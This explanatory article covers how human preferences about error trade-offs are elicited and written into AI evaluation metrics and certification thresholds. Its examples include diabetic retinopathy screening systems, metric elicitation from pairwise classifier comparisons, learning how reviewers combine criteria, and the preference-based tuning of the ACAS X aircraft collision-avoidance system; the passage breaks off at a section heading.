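# Building human preferences into the evaluation and certification of AI systems

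## What does it mean to build preferences into an evaluation or a certificate?

Developers, buyers and regulators test AI systems to learn how they behave and to decide which to release, buy or allow on the market. To get from test measurements to a decision, someone has to settle which kinds of behaviour to count, how bad each kind of error is and how good a result has to be. Building preferences into an evaluation or a certificate means settling those points by asking people, in a structured way, what they would choose, and writing their answers into the scoring rule or the pass mark. The methods for doing this come from economics, medicine and machine learning.

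Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Screening programmes photograph patients' eyes and refer those with more than mild damage to a specialist. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) compares two commercial AI systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on photographs of the same 758 patients in Poland. Human graders had found referable disease in 142 of the patients. IDx-DR missed one of these and raised 191 false alarms, while RetCAD missed 15 and raised 32. IDx-DR therefore had the higher sensitivity (the share of patients with referable disease that a test catches), at 99.3% against 89.4%. RetCAD had the higher specificity (the share of patients without referable disease that a test clears), at 94.8% against 69.0%.

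Switching from IDx-DR to RetCAD spares 159 people a needless referral but leaves 14 more people with undetected disease. Which system is better depends on whether one missed patient is worse than 159/14, or about 11.4, false alarms. We can't determine that from these counts, and a larger study would only make them more precise. The table adds up each system's errors in units of one false alarm.

| One missed patient counts as | IDx-DR total | RetCAD total | Better system |
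|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 192 | 47 | RetCAD |
| 9 false alarms | 200 | 167 | RetCAD |
| 11.4 false alarms | 202 | 202 | tie |
| 19 false alarms | 210 | 317 | IDx-DR |

Standard scores also contain an exchange rate between misses and false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, counts the two equally, and is 93.8% for RetCAD and 74.7% for IDx-DR. The Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus one) gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, so with 142 sick patients and 616 others, one miss counts as much as 616/142, or about 4.3, false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that sensitivity and specificity almost never matter equally in medicine, and that the exchange rate should come from the decision at hand. Their example is a model that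 estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A surgeon who chooses advanced surgery whenever that chance reaches 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and so treats the benefit of a necessary operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians from several countries gave cut-offs between 5% (19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) and 40% (1.5 per necessary one). If eye doctors disagreed as widely, their disagreement would be more than enough to reverse the order of IDx-DR and RetCAD.

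### Ranking systems and certifying them

An evaluation is a procedure that tests a system and judges the results. A metric is a number that summarises how well the system did on one or more aspects of its behaviour; Koyejo, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, calls it a "quantitative description of tradeoffs". A weight is the number that fixes how much one component counts in a combined metric, like the 9 or the 19 in the table. A threshold is the value of a metric at which a system passes or fails. (The surgeon's 10% is a threshold of another sort, since it sorts patients rather than systems.)

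*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) separates four purposes of evaluation: helping engineers find errors, helping buyers pick a model, showing operators and regulators whether a system is ready for use, and supporting research. A score that helps a buyer pick a model can be a poor guide for a regulator deciding whether a system is ready for use.

Certification is narrower than evaluation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) defines it as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet specified requirements, usually by issuing a mark or label. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) describes a numerical version, in which a system becomes certifiable once it reaches a threshold of reliability on the performance metrics.

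A ranking compares systems with one another and sets no minimum, so the best of a poor field still comes first. A certificate shows that a system met a minimum, without comparing it with others or showing by how much it passed. It also has consequences that a leaderboard place does not have by itself, since a maker may be unable to sell without it and a hospital may rely on it when buying. Yet systems with the same mark can differ so much that the mark gives a buyer little help in choosing between them. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, reports tests of eight systems with the CE mark, which signals that a product meets European requirements. The tests used images from about 200,000 visits to a screening programme in London. Sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the share of patients without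 referable disease whom the systems flagged anyway ranged from 13.5% to 69.5%.

### Five places where a preference can enter

Someone's preferences can enter an evaluation through what it measures, how much weight each measure gets, where the pass threshold is set, which test cases are chosen, and which people or models judge the outputs. They often enter without anyone having asked for them.

Preferences affect what an evaluation measures. The Polish comparison counted errors only on photographs that both systems had accepted as good enough. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, IDx-DR could not analyse the images of 438 out of 1,716 patients (25.5%), while RetCAD gave a score for every patient who had images. A clinic that has to call those patients back will want the evaluation to include that figure. If only sight-threatening disease is counted, the gap between the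 two systems in Poland nearly closes, since one missed one of the 36 patients with such disease and the other missed two.

Weights depend on what a system is used for and on who supplies them. Koyejo contrasts cancer diagnosis, where a false negative may be fatal, with the prediction of reoffending, where a false positive may keep someone in prison too long. People also differ over the same use. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered patients and professionals a hypothetical bowel scan that would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened but produce more false positives. The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false positives for that one cancer, which was the most the survey offered. The median professional accepted 1,250. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive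 Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes using such answers in benchmarks for AI models. The method would estimate each group's weight for each metric from survey choices, average the weights across groups, and score a model by the weighted sum. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the developers set all the weights. The proposal is purely theoretical, with no survey or tested model. Someone must also decide how much each group counts in the average, which is itself a preference, and known impossibility theorems limit what any rule for combining preferences can achieve.

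Pass thresholds vary even between products that do the same job. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the thresholds for IDx-DR were set in advance at 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. It reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity for a newer rival, AEYE-DS, which was therefore allowed to miss more disease but raise fewer false alarms. England's screening programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Of the eight systems that Rudnicka and colleagues tested, only Remidio exceeded both thresholds, with 87.0% and 80.9%. The other systems' results are not alarming, because all eight were meant to pass suspicious images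 to a human grader, so a false alarm would take up a grader's time rather than lead to a hospital visit. A threshold set for one job may therefore reflect the wrong preference for another.

Remidio's pass also depends on which visits are counted. Its 87.0% sensitivity excludes visits whose images the human graders found ungradable. Under the English rules, those patients go on for review, so one can reasonably count them among the people a system should flag. If they are included, Remidio's sensitivity falls to 80.3%, and none of the eight systems meets both thresholds.

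Judges matter most when no later event will show whether they were right. In the Polish study, three graders assessed each patient, and both systems were scored against the majority view. The graders' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 in the Polish group and 0.54 in the Indian group. Evaluations of language models often have no correct answer to check against, only a judge's preference, and the judge is now frequently another model. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on one set of conversations, and also that model judges favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) have a group of models judge one another against a written statement of values, with no correct labels,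 so the results depend mostly on which models and which statement are chosen.

### What counts as a preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people choose. A hospital that buys IDx-DR reveals something about how it weighs misses against false alarms, but the purchase also reflects the price, the camera it already owns and the terms of the sales contract. The main reason to ask people for their preferences is that a certifier often has to rule on a system before anybody has had the chance to choose it. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* gives the same reason for its survey method, which estimates trade-offs in situations that researchers cannot routinely observe. However, people may not act the way they say they would in a survey.

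A preference also differs from a value: preferring one answer or one scanner to another is a fact about a single comparison, while a value such as honesty or safety is a more general standard that can explain many comparisons. *Deep Value Benchmark (2025)* relies on this difference. It told participants which of two values a user held and asked them to predict which of two AI options the user would pick. In 91% of 200 trials, participants predicted the option that embodied the value, which suggests that people readily treat values as reasons for choices. Inferring a value from a choice is harder, because the same choice may come from a deep commitment or from a liking for a certain tone.

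A weighted sum also has no natural place for rights. If a system denies one group of patients a fair chance of treatment, that denial does not become acceptable because most people surveyed would accept it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group argues that standards bodies should not decide what certification is for, and that the values behind it should come from legitimate governmental processes. A survey can inform such a process but cannot replace it, because its respondents were not elected.

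Questions of fact are easily confused with questions about preferences. How many deaths a screening programme prevents is a factual question for epidemiologists, while how many false alarms a prevented death is worth is a question about preferences. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,018 UK adults and found that about two-thirds belonged to a group that strongly favoured screening. Their fitted model predicted that 76% to 92% of this group would take up a programme with harms and no benefits. They conclude that public health bodies remain responsible for appraising the evidence on benefits and harms. That seems right, because a strong liking for screening is no evidence that a given programme works.

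### From choices to weights

The survey by Dennison and colleagues was a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options described by several attributes. Each participant answered nine questions, each offering two screening programmes and the option of no screening. To turn such choices into weights, researchers assume a utility function, a formula that gives each option a score so that preferred options score higher. In the simplest version, an option's utility is a sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

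u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

People do not choose with perfect consistency, and a researcher never sees everything that moves them. Random-utility models therefore add a chance element to each option's score. With the usual assumption about how that element is distributed, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

When A and B have equal utilities, the probability of choosing A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's utility rises further above B's. For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers fit the weights by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

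Dennison and colleagues estimated a weight of −0.022 for each false negative and −0.002 for each false positive, per 1,000 people screened over a lifetime. Suppose that programme A has 10 false negatives and 300 false positives, that programme B has 50 and 200, and that they are otherwise alike. Then

u_A = −0.022 × 10 − 0.002 × 300 = −0.82

u_B = −0.022 × 50 − 0.002 × 200 = −1.50

The difference is 0.68, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.68)) is about 0.66. The model predicts that about two in three people who pick one of the two will pick A. If A's false positives rise to 500, the predicted share drops to 57%.

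The ratio of the two weights is 11, so one false negative counts as much as 11 false positives. This does not establish a near tie with the eye clinics' break-even point of 11.4, because the published weights are rounded and the true ratio could lie anywhere from about 9 to 15. More importantly, the meaning of a weight depends on the other attributes on the list. These respondents saw cancer deaths as a separate attribute, with a weight of −0.27 or larger in magnitude, so the 11 leaves out much of the harm of a missed cancer. The patients whom Boone and colleagues interviewed were not given deaths as a separate attribute, which probably explains part of the gap between 11 and 4,250.

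Developers also use the same formula to build systems. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, applies it both to metric elicitation, which recovers one person's error weights from comparisons of classifiers, and to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model to make the answers people preferred more likely. Training on preferences changes the system, while judging by them changes only the verdict on it. A maker of eye-screening software might use doctors' weights to decide how readily the software should flag a patient, and a certifier might use such weights to decide whether the software is good enough. If both take the weights from the same doctors and the same questions, a pass shows that the maker met the target. Any mistake in the target, such as a list that omits unreadable photographs, goes unnoticed at both stages.

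## How can one person's trade-offs be turned into a performance metric?

The choice between IDx-DR and RetCAD depended on whether one missed patient is worse than about 11.4 false alarms. With metric elicitation, a researcher can find out how many false alarms one person, such as an eye doctor, considers as bad as one missed patient. The researcher shows the doctor pairs of classifiers (systems that sort cases into classes, here ill and healthy) and asks which she would rather use. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. The researcher assumes that the doctor already judges classifiers by some consistent rule, even if she could not write it down, and tries to recover that rule with as few questions as possible.

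### Four counts and two weights

A confusion matrix records the four things that can happen when a classifier judges a case. True positives (TP) are ill people it flags, and false negatives (FN) are ill people it misses. True negatives (TN) are healthy people it clears, and false positives (FP) are healthy people it flags. When two classifiers judge the same patients, two of the counts are enough, because every ill person who is not a true positive is a false negative, and every healthy person who is not a true negative is a false positive. A rule that gives each of the four outcomes its own value therefore boils down to

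score = m₁₁·TP + m₀₀·TN

plus a constant that is the same for every classifier. The weight m₁₁ says how much better it is to catch an ill person than to miss her, and m₀₀ says how much better it is to clear a healthy person than to flag him. Doubling both weights changes no ranking, so only their ratio matters, and it is convenient to make them add up to 1.

Suppose that two classifiers screen the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill.

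| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 95 | 70 |
| False negatives | 5 | 30 |
| True negatives | 720 | 880 |
| False positives | 180 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 95.0% |
| 0.875·TP + 0.125·TN | 173.1 | 171.3 |

B scores much higher than A on accuracy. With weights of 0.875 for a missed patient and 0.125 for a false alarm, one missed patient counts as much as seven false alarms, and A scores slightly higher. A catches 25 more ill people than B but raises 160 more false alarms. That is 6.4 false alarms for each extra person caught, just under the seven at which A and B would score the same.

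Although asking the doctor for the 0.875 would be simpler, Hiranandani and colleagues use comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they have to put an absolute number on a preference. A pair like A and B shows her what each choice would do to patients, and she only has to say which she prefers.

### Searching along a curve

The researcher needs classifiers to ask the doctor about. Many classifiers estimate each person's probability of being ill and flag everyone at or above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more ill people but clears fewer healthy ones, so the possible cut-offs trace a curve from "flag everyone" to "flag no one". If the estimated probabilities are right, no classifier that uses the same information can lie beyond this curve. The curve also bulges outwards, so for any two positive weights the score rises to a single peak along it and then falls. The researcher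 can therefore find the doctor's weights by finding her favourite point on the curve.

Hiranandani and colleagues use a single angle θ to set the weights on true positives (m₁₁ = cos θ) and true negatives (m₀₀ = sin θ). At 0° only true positives count, at 90° only true negatives count, and at 45° both count equally, as in ordinary accuracy.

1. Mark five equally spaced angles across the current interval, which at the start runs from 0° to 90°. For each angle, find the classifier on the curve that scores best under those weights.
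2. Ask the doctor to compare each classifier with the next one along, which makes four questions.
3. If she prefers the first to the second, or the second to the third, her peak lies in the first half of the interval, so keep that half. If not, but she prefers the third to the fourth, keep the middle half. Otherwise keep the second half.
4. Repeat until the interval is no wider than a chosen tolerance ε.

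For example, a doctor with weights of 0.875 and 0.125 has an angle of about 8°. The first five angles are 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°, and the matching classifiers flag people whose probability of illness is at least 0%, 29%, 50%, 71% and 100%. She prefers the 29% cut-off to the 50% one because both lie past her peak and 29% is nearer to it, so the interval shrinks to 0°–45°. In the next round she prefers the classifier for 11.25° to the one for 22.5°, which shrinks the interval to 0°–22.5°. After five rounds it is less than 3° wide.

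Each round halves the interval, so the number of questions grows only with log(1/ε). Getting within one degree takes seven rounds, or 28 questions, and getting within a tenth of a degree takes ten rounds, or 40 questions. Hiranandani and colleagues also prove that no other method can beat this rate. Intuitively, a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities.

The weights also tell the maker of a classifier where to put its cut-off. If a person has probability p of being ill, flagging her brings an expected gain of p·m₁₁, and clearing her brings (1 − p)·m₀₀. Flagging is the better choice when the first is at least as large as the second, which is when

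p ≥ m₀₀ / (m₁₁ + m₀₀).

For the doctor above, the best cut-off is 12.5%. The surgeon in Van Calster and colleagues' example worked in reverse, from a cut-off of 10% to a ratio of nine to one. The formula requires calibrated probabilities. If a model reports 12.5% for people who actually have a 30% chance of being ill, a cut-off of 12.5% will clear many people the doctor would want flagged.

The method allows for some mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person may give the "wrong" answer on any pair, but Hiranandani and colleagues assume that she errs only when the two scores differ by less than some small amount. They prove that the error in the weights then has two parts, one proportional to ε and one proportional to the square root of that small amount. Asking more questions shrinks only the first part. The assumption also leaves out careless mistakes on easy questions. Early in the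 search, such a mistake can discard the part of the interval that contains the right answer, and the search never goes back to it.

Limited data cause a different problem, because a finite test set turns the smooth curve into a series of steps, and the search can get stuck on one. Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search on 28 made-up metrics, with a computer answering the questions according to each one. On 569 breast cancer cases, the search missed the true angle by more than 0.02 radians (about 1°) for 79% of the metrics and by more than 0.11 radians (about 6°) for 7%. On a larger dataset of 19,020 records, the failure rates were 57% and zero. A different setting of the underlying model raised the 7% to 43%. When the weights are lopsided, a small error in the angle can also mean a large error in the trade-off. For the doctor who counts a miss as seven false alarms, an error of 0.05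 radians could turn the seven into anything from 5 to 11.

### Ten people judge a cancer test

All of those tests used simulated answers. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, tried the search on ten real people. They were between 25 and 28 years old and had some experience of machine learning or biomedical research at a university, though half reported no knowledge of healthcare. Hiranandani fitted a simple model to a public dataset of 699 breast cancer cases, about 35% of them malignant, and smoothed the resulting curve to remove the steps. Each question showed two "computer systems" as charts of outcomes for 100 patients and asked which one the subject would prefer their doctor to use. The search stopped once the interval was no wider than 0.05. This took five halvings with at most three questions each, so a subject answered no more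 than 15. Without announcing the change, Hiranandani then showed each subject 15 more pairs, chosen at random, to check whether the subject's new metric predicted the answers.

The table groups the subjects by their weights. Its last column applies the weights to classifiers A and B.

| Weight on TP | Weight on TN | One miss counts as | Subjects | Correct predictions out of 15 | Better classifier |
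|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.969 | 0.031 | 31 false alarms | 2 | 13, 15 | A |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 7 false alarms | 3 | 13, 14, 14 | A |
| 0.859 | 0.141 | 6.1 false alarms | 3 | 13, 15, 15 | B |
| 0.672 | 0.328 | 2.0 false alarms | 1 | 11 | B |
| 0.641 | 0.359 | 1.8 false alarms | 1 | 13 | B |

All ten people gave more weight to catching cancers, but their exchange rates ranged from about 2 to 31, and five would favor A and five B. The three people with a weight of 0.859 are among those favoring B, although the search was too coarse to distinguish them reliably from the three at 0.875.

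Across all ten subjects, the metrics predicted 136 of 150 answers, or 91%. Hiranandani points out that the study had no baseline for comparison, but a rough one can be calculated. The test pairs came from a disc around the centre of the range of possible results, so the direction from one system to the other was random. In about half of such pairs, one system both catches more cancers and raises fewer false alarms, and any metric with positive weights will pick it. If a subject answered exactly according to weights of 0.875 and 0.125, plain accuracy would predict about 80% of the answers, and the rule "pick the system that misses fewer cancers" would predict about 95%. Most subjects said in interviews that they had mostly gone by the number of missed cancers. The 91% is therefore compatible with the search having worked, but it is not evidence that the elicited weights predict people's choices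 better than that rule.

The interviews are more informative. All the subjects said that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, but none could say with confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two systems was easier than answering that question, which supports the decision to ask for comparisons. Some subjects also said that it would have helped to know the stage of the cancers, and one wanted to know how much a patient would pay for a false alarm and how much distress it would cause. Their weights probably reflect guesses about such facts as well as preferences. The subjects were ten young researchers, so a certifier cannot learn from them what weights practising doctors would give. The study also did not repeat the search to check whether a person would get the same weights twice.

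### Fairness, curved metrics and running costs

Some common metrics are ratios rather than sums. The F-measure, for example, combines the share of ill people whom a classifier flags with the share of flagged people who are ill. For such metrics, Hiranandani and colleagues also search for the classifier that the person likes least, then look for a formula that fits both the most-liked and the least-liked classifier.

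A doctor may also care about who bears the errors. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, add a penalty for differences between groups of patients. With two groups and the two classes ill and healthy, their metric is a cost, so that lower is better:

cost = (1 − λ)(a₁M + a₂F) + λ(b₁|M₁ − M₂| + b₂|F₁ − F₂|)

Here M is the share of ill people the classifier misses, and F is the share of healthy people it flags. M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates in the two groups, and F₁ and F₂ are the false-alarm rates. The a's are the weights on the errors, and the b's are the weights on the gaps between the groups. λ sets how much the gaps matter compared with the errors, from 0 (only the errors count) to 1 (only the gaps count).

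The method estimates these unknowns in stages, because a single set of questions would mix them together. The first set uses classifiers that treat both groups identically, so the gaps are zero and the answers depend only on the a's. In the next set, one group gets a classifier that gives everyone the same label. If it flags every member, for example, no sick member is missed and every healthy member gets a false alarm, so the researcher knows in advance which group has the higher rate of each error. The absolute values then become ordinary differences, and the researcher can solve for the b's. A final search along a single line finds λ.

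The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, which is good by the standards of the theory but still a lot for a person. At the precision Hiranandani and colleagues used in their tests, their formulas give about 550 questions for two classes and two groups, and about 6,000 for three classes and three groups. Some questions would also be strange, since few doctors have a view on a system that flags every member of one group. The tests used only simulated users. The method recovered the weights closely, and when it ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets, the order was almost identical to the order under the true metric. Metrics with equal weights or a preset λ did worse. These results show that the algorithm works if people have a metric of this form and answer according to it, but the tests did not check whether people do.

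In that formula, a gap of ten percentage points counts exactly twice as much as a gap of five. Someone who thinks that one large gap is worse than two gaps half its size needs a curved metric. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to metrics with squared terms, such as 1 minus the average squared error rate across classes. A classifier that gets 90% of each of two classes right scores 0.99 on this metric, while one that gets 100% of one and 80% of the other right scores 0.98, although both average 90%. To recover such a metric, the researcher picks several points in the space of possible results and runs the linear search in a small neighbourhood of each, where the curve is almost straight. The slopes from these neighbourhoods together give the curved formula. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of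 questions is close to the lowest possible, and they again test the method on simulated users. Real users may be slow to answer the questions, because classifiers from a small neighbourhood are nearly alike, and people in the cancer study took longest over such pairs.

A hospital buying a classifier will also want to know its running cost and response time. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds such features to the weighted sum. The method compares each of the other features with accuracy on one class, using a separate search for each. It needed 120 questions for two classes and two extra features, and 200 for three of each. In both cases the recovered weights matched the true ones to two decimal places.

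These results come from synthetic data in which Bhateja and colleagues chose the exact curve along which accuracy trades off against cost. A real buyer has a handful of products and no such curve. The method also fails for features that are good only up to a point, such as the length of a chatbot's answer. Bhateja and colleagues also warn that it learns the preferences of one practitioner, who may not bear the consequences. A doctor might favour a fast system to treat more patients, while the patient would rather wait for an accurate one. Combining several people's weights is a separate problem.

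### Judgments that are not weighted sums

All these methods fix the form of the metric first, then search for the numbers in it. The search will return weights even if the form is wrong. For example, a doctor who refuses any system that misses more than 5% of cancers is using a rule that no pair of weights can express. Such rules seem to be common. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites interviews by Keswani and colleagues about who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

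Kitch and Shah try to learn how evaluators, such as hotel guests and reviewers of scientific papers, combine their scores on several criteria into the overall score they give. They assume only that a higher score on one criterion, with the others unchanged, never lowers the overall score. This assumption allows for thresholds, and for criteria that matter more when scores on others are high.

Kitch and Shah also show how a weighted sum can mislead. Suppose reviewers accept a paper only if it is both sound and novel, and treat the two criteria alike. They see 10 papers that are both, 30 that are only sound and 10 that are only novel. The best-fitting weighted sum (with no constant term) gives soundness a weight of 0.14 and novelty a weight of 0.43. An analyst would conclude that novelty matters three times as much to the reviewers, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of papers they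 saw. Kitch and Shah also prove that for some patterns of judgment, the error of a weighted sum stays above a fixed minimum however many reviews one collects, even if the sum includes interactions between criteria. The minimum their proof guarantees is tiny, about 1/18,000 of the largest possible squared error, so data are needed to show how much harm weighted sums do in practice.

Their algorithm makes a compromise between a weighted sum and a fully flexible rule. It looks for the rule that minimises

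(average squared error on the reviews) + λ × (average squared distance from the nearest weighted sum)

among all rules that respect the one assumption. This λ has nothing to do with the one in the fairness metric. When it is very large the result is a weighted sum, and when it is zero the rule can take any shape that never falls as a criterion rises. The algorithm tries 20 values of λ on three-quarters of the reviews, keeps the value that best predicts the remaining quarter, and then fits the rule again on all of them. Kitch and Shah prove that if the evaluators really do use a weighted sum, the method's error is at most a constant factor worse than that of ordinary linear regression. For any other rule that fits the assumption, the error shrinks to zero as reviews accumulate, but the guaranteed rate is slow. With six criteria, halving the guaranteed error takes roughly 64 times as many reviews.

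In simulations with evaluators whose overall score depended on their weakest criterion, linear regression had about 1.2 times the error of the new method after 50 reviews and more than 13 times after 1,000. The improvement was smaller on real hotel ratings. Kitch and Shah used between about 197,000 and 371,000 Tripadvisor reviews at a time, each with star ratings for value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. On the reviews from 2019, the new method cut the squared error in predicting the overall rating from 0.245 to 0.217. Most of the remaining error comes from guests who gave the same six ratings but different overall ratings, which no rule based on those six ratings could predict. The method removed 69% of the error that a better rule could remove. The learned rule also shows a pattern that weights would hide, which is that for a hotel with three stars on everything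 else, raising service from one star to two makes a large difference to the overall rating, while raising it from four to five makes almost none.

The gain therefore depends on what the rule is for. Kitch and Shah themselves suspect that linear regression is good enough for predicting ratings from noisy data. A certifier writing the evaluators' standard into a scoring rule has more reason to care about getting the shape right, because a wrong shape would become part of the rule, whereas unexplained differences between guests would not.

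Overall ratings in conference reviews depart further from a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers there score presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and give an overall rating from 0 to 10. The algorithm selected λ = 0, the most flexible setting, and the pure weighted sum predicted held-out reviews worse than any other setting. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria were scored 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were scored 3 or 4.

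The same method can compare human and machine evaluators. On papers from ICLR 2024, GPT-4o, now an old model, came much closer than Llama 3.1 70b to combining the criteria the way human reviewers did. GPT-4o was also far more consistent than the humans, with an unexplained error of 0.32 against their 1.25, though this may be partly because it used a narrower range of scores.

Unlike metric elicitation, this method needs no specially designed questions, but it does need a great many ratings, which in these tests came from thousands of people. The learned rule describes the reviewers as a group, and any one of them may disagree with it. Kitch and Shah compared each reviewer's actual rating with the one the group's rule gives for the same three scores, and found a median difference of about 0.8 points. If the conference had accepted the papers with the highest average rating, replacing every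 rating with the group's version would have changed 16% of decisions. Some reviewers who differed from the rule may have had good reasons that the three criteria do not capture. The 16% figure is also high largely because many papers were close to the cut-off. For 38% of the papers, a single reviewer moving by one step on the rating scale could have changed the outcome.

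## How were aviation experts' preferences used to design an approved collision-avoidance system?

In metric elicitation, only simulated users and ten young researchers answered the questions. Engineers developing ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, asked dozens of aviation experts to compare designs and used their answers to tune the software.

Large airliners already carry an alarm called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). It warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if there is a risk of collision, issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". TCAS follows many hand-written rules, and *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains why such rules fall short. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller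 who contradicted it. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse its advice in time. TCAS also gives too many alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of them come during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

A designer can usually prevent a few more near collisions by making the alarm more sensitive, but pilots will then get more needless instructions and may stop trusting them.

### Penalties inside the system

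ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a decision model. The model describes an encounter by the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the current advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation. It assigns a large penalty to a near collision, a small one to an advisory and an extra one to reversing an earlier advisory. A computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. It stores the results in a table, which the onboard equipment checks once a second.

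If the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 10 points for an alert, then in a single decision the system should alert if doing so lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 10/10,000, or 0.1 percentage points. Raising the alert penalty to 50 points raises that cut-off to 0.5 percentage points, so the system alerts less often and prevents fewer near collisions. The ratio of the doctor's weights set the cut-off for flagging a patient in the same way.

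The real model has dozens of penalties, and engineers can only learn their combined effect by simulating it. At first, a team of experts tuned the penalties by hand over six rounds, reviewing simulated results and setting priorities for the next changes. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that, compared with TCAS, the resulting version cut the risk of a near collision by almost half and the number of alerts by 40%. However, it issued over a third more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because the decision model did not include such approaches.

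### Weights for judging the results

Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, a master's thesis sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), replaced part of this hand-tuning with elicited preferences. The experts did not set the penalties. Their preferences determined the weights in a separate utility function, which scores a finished design on its simulated results, and a search program then looked for the penalties that produce the highest score. The utility function is

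score = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ, with u = exp(−m²/t²) for each metric,

where m is the design's result on a metric (such as its rate of near collisions), t is the target for that metric and p is the weight. A design gets 1 on a metric for a result of zero, 0.37 for just meeting the target and 0.02 for a result twice as high as the target. The formula in the thesis lacks the minus sign. Without it, a design would score higher for causing more near collisions, although Lepird treats higher scores as better and uses positive weights, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

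Lepird's method finds the weights by having an expert compare pairs of designs and say which is better, or that neither is. The method is Bayesian, so it keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and revises these probabilities after each answer. Later answers can therefore outweigh a mistaken one, unlike in the binary search of metric elicitation.

The method starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the designers believe before they ask anyone. For ACAS X, Lepird gave each weight an exponential prior with the designers' own guess as its mean. The method also assumes that an expert's weights wobble from one question to the next around a stable average μ. The probability that the expert prefers design X to design Y is then

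P(X over Y) = Φ(μ·d / s).

Here d lists the differences between the two designs' scores on each metric, μ·d is the weighted sum of those differences, and s is the standard deviation that the wobble gives to this sum. Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. (The thesis divides by the variance, s², which does not follow from its own assumptions.)

Suppose X scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for sparing pilots needless alerts, while Y scores 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose also that the weight an expert gives each score varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An expert whose weights average 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for sparing needless alerts would pick X 19% of the time. An expert whose weights average 0.8 and 0.2 would pick it 96% of the time. If the expert picks X, the second pair of weights becomes about five times as probable, relative to the first pair,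 as it was before the question.

Comparing two designs that differ only on a metric whose weight is already known would provide no new information. To choose a more informative comparison, the program calculates, for every available pair of designs, how uncertain the weights would remain after each possible answer. It averages these uncertainties according to how likely each answer is, and asks about the pair with the lowest average.

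In Lepird's optimisation cycle, the program searches for a while with guessed weights, experts compare some of the designs it has found, and the search resumes with weights updated from their answers. Experts therefore compare only designs that the engineers could build.

### Reliable and unreliable simulated experts

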